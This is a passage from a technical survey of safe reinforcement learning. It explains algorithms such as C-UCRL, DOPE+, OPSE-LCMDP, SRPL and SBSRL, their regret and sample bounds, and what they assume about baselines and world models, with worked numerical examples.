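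Their algorithm, C-UCRL, averages the recorded rewards and costs for each pair of state and action, then adds the same confidence width to both averages:

width = √( log( S·A·(m + 1)·π²t³ / 3δ ) / 2N )

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of constraints, t is the current step, N is the number of visits to the state-action pair, δ is the permitted failure probability and π is the mathematical constant. The algorithm adds the width to the reward, which is optimistic and draws the agent towards pairs it has rarely tried, and also to the cost, which is pessimistic. It caps both sums at 1 and solves the linear programme with them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true cost lies below its upper bound at all times, so every policy that satisfies the programme's constraints is feasible.

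Suppose the courier can take a new route that costs 1 on every fifth trip, or 0.2 on average, and an old one that costs nothing. With δ = 0.05 and no data, the upper bound on the new route's cost is 1, so the courier can take it with probability at most p = 0.25. After 1,000 trips, 100 of them on the new route, the width is 0.36. Adding this to the average cost of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.56, so p can rise to 0.44. The bound falls to 0.25 only after about 7,000 trips on the new route. The courier can then take the new route every time, which would have been safe from the start.

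The delay protects the courier against misleading samples. A route with an average cost of 0.3 is over the budget, but its average over the first ten trips is 0.2 or less 38% of the time. An algorithm that used only the sample average would often accept this route.

Theorists measure the reward lost to such delays as regret, the total shortfall in return relative to the best feasible policy. Zheng and Ratliff prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the regret of C-UCRL after T steps grows no faster than T^¾. The average loss per step therefore shrinks as 1/T^¼, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. Part of the loss comes from running the baseline. In round k, the agent follows the baseline for h steps and its new policy for (k − 1)h steps, so the baseline makes up about 2% of the steps in the first 100 rounds.

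The proof assumes that the linear programme has a solution in every round. It may not have one in the first round, because the widths are still so large that even the baseline appears to exceed the budget. In practice, Zheng and Ratliff keep running the baseline until it passes the pessimistic test, and they leave a theoretical guarantee to future work.

### Learning the dynamics as well

When the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, upper bounds on the costs of individual steps are not enough. Suppose an action has a 3% chance of leading to a state with a future cost of 10, but the agent estimates the chance at 1%. Even if the agent knows the cost of every state exactly, it will predict a future cost of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

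The remedy is to add a second margin, U, for possible error in the transition probabilities. The pessimistic cost of a step is then the recorded average plus the confidence width for the cost plus U. DOPE, which Wachi and colleagues marked as safe during training, makes U proportional to the episode length H, because a wrongly predicted transition can lead to as much as H of later cost. The factor in U is 2H, or 2,000 when H = 1,000. Yu and colleagues prove that a main factor of 8√H, or about 253, is enough in their version, DOPE+, because random changes in the predicted cost cannot be as large as H at every step. Their variances must add up to the variance of the whole episode's cost.

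The new margin also has extra terms, one of which is enormous for any realistic amount of data. In a problem with five states, two actions, ten steps per episode, 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this term is about 9 billion divided by roughly the number of visits to a state-action pair, and it is added to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. A pair can receive at most 100,000 visits at a given step, so the term is always at least about 90,000, and an agent that applied the formula literally would never accept any policy except the baseline. An implementation can use a smaller constant, but then the theorem no longer applies.

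The table gives regret bounds over K episodes for problems small enough to list every state. All leave out logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Sum of overruns | Strictly safe baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (Efroni and colleagues) | H²√(S²AK) | grows at the same rate as the regret | not needed |
| OptPess-LP (2021) | H³√(S³AK) / ξ | 0 | needed |
| DOPE (2022) | H³√(S²AK) / ξ | 0 | needed |
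| DOPE+ | H^2.5 √(S²AK) / ξ | 0 | needed |

OptCMDP needs no baseline because it accepts some violations, as the courier with two unfamiliar routes must. The other three stay within the budget with high probability, but their regret bounds grow as the gap between the budget and the baseline's cost shrinks. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 and a baseline that costs 15, DOPE's bound is 100 times as large as OptCMDP's, so guaranteeing the same average regret would take 10,000 times as many episodes. DOPE+'s bound is only about three times as large, which means ten times as many episodes. DOPE and DOPE+ use the same kind of margin, so the large difference between their bounds suggests that much of the extra regret attributed to safety came from loose proofs.

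No algorithm can achieve worst-case regret below H^1.5 √(SAK), even without a constraint. DOPE+ comes within a factor of √S of this limit if the gap is a fixed fraction of the episode length.

### How many samples a feasible policy takes

Other theorems bound the number of samples an agent needs to output a good policy, but not the harm it does while learning. Many assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the agent chooses.

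HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, sample every pair equally often and then search all the models consistent with the data for the policy with the highest return. Unlike DOPE, this method is optimistic about costs as well, because the model that fits the data best may have no feasible policy at all. The resulting policy therefore may exceed each budget by up to ε, and its return is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. With N constraints, the total number of samples is

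(256/ε²) · S²AH³ · log( 12(N + 2)SAH / δ )

For 20 states, four actions, ten steps, one constraint, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 540 billion samples. Having ten constraints instead of one would add only about 10%, since the number of constraints, N, appears inside the logarithm. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues conclude that large numbers of constraints are not a major obstacle in physical systems. That seems right for the number of samples, but the method samples every state-action pair equally often, including the dangerous ones. They acknowledge that this is unsuitable for systems where some states are unsafe.

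The agent can remove the remaining ε of violation by aiming slightly below the budget. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) use this method in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and prove that the number of samples grows as 1/ε², where ε is now only the shortfall in return. In the best earlier zero-violation result they cite, the number grew as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε took 32 times as many samples instead of four, although that method did not need a generative model. "Zero violation" here describes the final policy.

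The margin must be smaller than the slack φ of the safest policy, or no policy would be left. A small slack therefore forces the agent to estimate costs precisely. Bai and colleagues cite a lower bound from 2022 that shows this is unavoidable in the worst case. Compared with the lower bound for problems without constraints, it is larger by a factor of

1 / ( φ(1 − γ) )²

For γ = 0.99 and a slack of 1 in discounted cost, the factor is 10,000. Halving the slack quadruples the factor. Better proofs can tighten the bound for DOPE but cannot remove this dependence on the slack.

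### Linear function approximation

Counting visits to each state is useless for a robot that never sees the same state twice. Theory is most developed for the linear case, where n known features describe each state and action, and every policy's value function is a weighted sum of those features. The agent only has to learn the n weights, and data from one state reduces uncertainty about others with similar features.

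Kitamura and colleagues first explain their approach for a one-step problem. Each action is a vector a of n features. The matrix Λ is the identity plus the sum of aaᵀ over all past actions, and the uncertainty about a new action is

β(a) = √( aᵀΛ⁻¹a )

Suppose there are two features and the agent has taken the action (1, 0) a hundred times. Its uncertainty about (1, 0) has fallen from 1 to 0.10, but it is still 1 for (0, 1) and 0.80 for (0.6, 0.8). The formula shows which directions the data do not cover. An ensemble of neural networks trained on the same hundred records might agree on all three actions, even though they have data on only the first.

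The agent runs the baseline only while the confidence width for the baseline's cost exceeds half the gap ξ. Afterwards, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is acceptable. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the baseline runs at most about (1/ξ²)·log K times, up to factors that do not depend on the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples this bound.

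Once it is over, a mixture of the baseline and the best feasible policy π\* passes the pessimistic test. The largest share of π\* that the proof allows is

α = (ξ − w₀) / (ξ − w₀ + w\*)

where w₀ and w\* are twice the confidence widths of the baseline and of π\*. With ξ = 0.2, w₀ = 0.1 and w\* = 0.4, the share is 0.2. When the widths have shrunk to w₀ = 0.02 and w\* = 0.06, it is 0.75. The agent never computes this mixture, which it could not do without knowing π\*. It serves only to prove that the safe options expand quickly enough.

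Pessimism about cost can keep the agent from trying the best policy, so the agent must be more optimistic about reward to compensate. In the one-step problem, the reward bonus is the cost margin multiplied by 1 + 2B/ξ, where B bounds the size of the unknown weights. For B = 1 and ξ = 0.1, this factor is 21. It produces the 1/ξ in the regret bound. Every known algorithm with zero violation has such a factor in front of √K, and it is not known whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

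Longer episodes are harder because the constraint applies to a whole policy rather than to single actions. The full algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, gives each action a probability that rises exponentially with the sum of its optimistic reward value and λ times its pessimistic safety value. Before each episode, it finds λ by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that must contain it. A primal-dual method also searches for λ, but raises it after exceeding the budget.

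With high probability, the algorithm meets the budget in every episode, and its regret is at most about √(n⁵H⁸K)/ξ, plus a term that depends on 1/ξ². Its computation grows polynomially and does not depend on the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues describe it as the first method for linear problems to combine these properties. The best earlier algorithm allowed total violations of order √K and needed computation of order K^H, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of ten steps. But its regret bound was smaller, at √(n³H⁴K). With ten features and ten steps, the new bound is 1,000 times larger even before dividing by the gap ξ, so guaranteeing the same average regret would take about a million times as many episodes.

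### What neural networks lack

A strictly safe baseline can protect an agent with neural networks just as well as one with a linear model. But once the agent departs from the baseline, the proof no longer applies to neural networks, because the rest of it relies on properties they lack.

The linear analysis assumes that the features are fixed in advance and represent every relevant value function exactly. A network learns its features during training, so what counts as "similar" keeps changing. Bootstrapping makes this worse because a network may be unable to represent its own targets, whereas in a linear problem the target in the Bellman equation is a weighted sum of the same features, whatever the current estimate.

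The proof also needs an upper bound that holds for every policy the agent might choose. β(a) provides such a bound for linear models, but disagreement between networks does not. Finally, the agent must find the best policy that passes the pessimistic test, or one nearly as good, but gradient descent on a network may stop at a poor policy or at one that slightly fails the test.

Practical methods therefore approximate what the theorem requires. They take prior knowledge from earlier tasks, a simulator or recorded data, and in each case the agent's safety depends on the accuracy of something other than the original cost critic.

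### Safety representations from earlier experience

The least demanding of these methods gives the policy information about nearby danger. In a grid-world experiment by Mani and colleagues, an agent explored better when it was given each square's distance from water. Their method, SRPL, learns a similar quantity. A network called the steps-to-cost model takes a state and outputs the probabilities that harm is one step away, two steps away and so on, up to a limit. The policy receives these probabilities as an extra input. To train the network, the algorithm labels every state after each episode with the number of steps that passed before the next harm.

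The targets are counted steps and contain no other estimates, so bootstrapping errors cannot build up in them. The table compares CPO with and without the extra input, over five runs per task.

| Task | Harm during training | CPO | CPO with SRPL | Final performance, CPO | Final performance, with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | drops | 6,667 | 4,797 | return 4,154 | return 7,176 |
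| Driving in traffic | total cost | 2,715 | 1,997 | 9% success | 47% success |
| Navigation in Safety Gym | cost per 1,000 steps | 16.1 | 14.9 | return 6.3 | return 11.6 |

The gain in performance is much larger than the gain in safety. In the navigation task, the limit was 10 per episode, so if episodes had the usual 1,000 steps, the average policy during training still exceeded the limit by about 50%. The networks in these runs started from random weights, and the agent had to experience harm before the model could predict it.

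The model can provide prior knowledge if it was trained on another task. Mani and colleagues trained it on a task where the robot presses buttons and then used it, unchanged, in the navigation task. The agent learned faster and met its constraint sooner than with plain CPO. A model trained on the navigation task itself gave better final results, because the hazards in the two tasks are distributed differently. Further training of the transferred model closed most of this gap and kept the early safety advantage.

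This method needs an accurate prediction of the distance to harm, and that prediction depends on how earlier policies behaved. If they always turned away from a cliff, the model learns that the cliff edge is far from harm. Mani and colleagues note that the model also predicts low risk at the start of a long one-way track to an unsafe state, because the harm is many steps away, even though the agent can no longer avoid it.

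### A safety policy trained beforehand

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use a safety policy that overrides the learning policy when needed, which is closer to the baseline in theoretical work. The safety policy has no information about the goals of the later task. The approach relies on the dynamics being the same everywhere, so that a drone that can steady itself in one part of a room can do so in another.

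The safety policy trained for 2 million steps on a cart that balances a pole and 2.5 million on a drone, starting episodes from many states, which is possible only in simulation. The second policy then trained to reach goals, for 500,000 steps on the cart and 1 million on the drone. In this phase, the worst of 12 cart runs made 27 mistakes and the worst of nine drone runs made seven, while some runs made none. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an ordinary method without protection, partly because some goals lay close to the boundary that the safety policy avoids.

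Most of the variation came from the pretraining. One safety policy for the cart had no mistakes in any of its three runs, while another had more than 25 in its worst run. With the setting used for the main results, the safety policy was in control every time the cart failed, as in most failures of Recovery RL. The agent had detected the danger but switched to the safety policy too late. The safety critics typically disagreed strongly before a failure, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states.

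A stricter switching rule can compensate. When the cart's safety policy took over at a predicted 30 steps from the safe region instead of 70, the agent made no mistakes in any run but reached few goals. The safety policy and its estimate of how well it can recover must therefore both be accurate in states that the learning policy will choose later. Both phases ran in simulation, so the experiments do not include the differences a real drone would introduce.

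### World models and sampled dynamics

An agent can also use its data to learn a world model, which predicts the environment's next state or observation. It can then train its policy on episodes simulated with this model, where a crash does no harm. SafeDreamer, which Weidong Huang and colleagues presented in 2024, builds on this idea. Mani and colleagues describe the approach as combining world models with Lagrangian methods.

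Imagined episodes are easy to generate, so the agent can estimate the cost of a new policy from a very large number of them before it acts. But if the training data contain no example of a rare harm, a million imagined episodes may all have a cost of 0. Vignola and colleagues tested MBPO, which learns a model but adds no safety margin, and it exceeded the cost limit in some tasks.

Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL) uses several models and requires the policy to stay within the budget in every one. Suppose five models predict costs of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 for a policy, and the budget is 25. The mean is 17.4, so a test on the mean would accept the policy, but SBSRL rejects it because one model predicts a cost of 30. As data accumulate, the models become more alike and more policies pass.

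To encourage exploration, SBSRL uses a constraint instead of a bonus, requiring the policy to pass through states where the models are uncertain enough to be informative. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the constraint has no effect. When no safe policy is informative enough, exploration stops. In a pendulum task, SBSRL found a near-optimal policy sooner than ActSafe, which ignores reward for its first few episodes.

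The theory uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction and an uncertainty for every state and action. It assumes a known limit on how far the true dynamics can differ from the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe, with slack Δ, under all dynamics within that limit. The second assumption serves the same purpose as the strictly safe baseline. Under these and some further conditions, every episode's policy is feasible with high probability, and the agent finds a nearly optimal one after finitely many episodes. This policy is nearly optimal only among those the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones, so the agent may never find a better policy if reaching it requires passing through unsafe ones.

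The safety proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth everywhere, and the allowed error shrinks with the square of the episode length. With process noise of 0.1, two state variables, 100 steps, costs of up to 1 per step and Δ = 1, the prediction error must be below 0.000007. The experiments used 30 samples. For 30 independent samples to include a close enough model with 95% probability, each would need at least a 9.5% chance of being that close, which is hard to believe for such a small tolerance. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the proof can require many samples and report that far fewer suffice in practice. Their main Gaussian-process experiments also draw a new sample at every step, which the theory does not cover. This procedure led to no violations in either of two simulated tasks over five runs, whereas a version that applied the constraint only to the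 average model had violations in both.

Gaussian processes become too slow for large problems, so Vignola and colleagues also built a version of SBSRL with five neural networks, though they state that the theorems do not cover it. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car driving round an obstacle made of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a budget of 15 that allowed light contact. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 real transitions, or about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second. Over the next 75 episodes, in each of three runs, SBSRL improved on this policy and kept the cost within the budget. A version that used the mean of the cost estimates started from the same data but had higher costs. Evidence from a real machine is rare, but three runs with one obstacle provide little information about infrequent failures.

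The neural version still has a cost critic, which takes the model's index as an extra input and estimates a separate cost for each model. The agent therefore needs accurate critics as well as at least one accurate model, and both depend on what the initial data cover. For example, data from a cautious driver cover the states near that driver's usual path but provide little information about a route the driver never took.

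Vignola and colleagues report that SBSRL stayed within its limits throughout online training on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task. In these tests, the policy that supplied the initial data could itself be unsafe, and the training curves do not include any harm it did while collecting that data.
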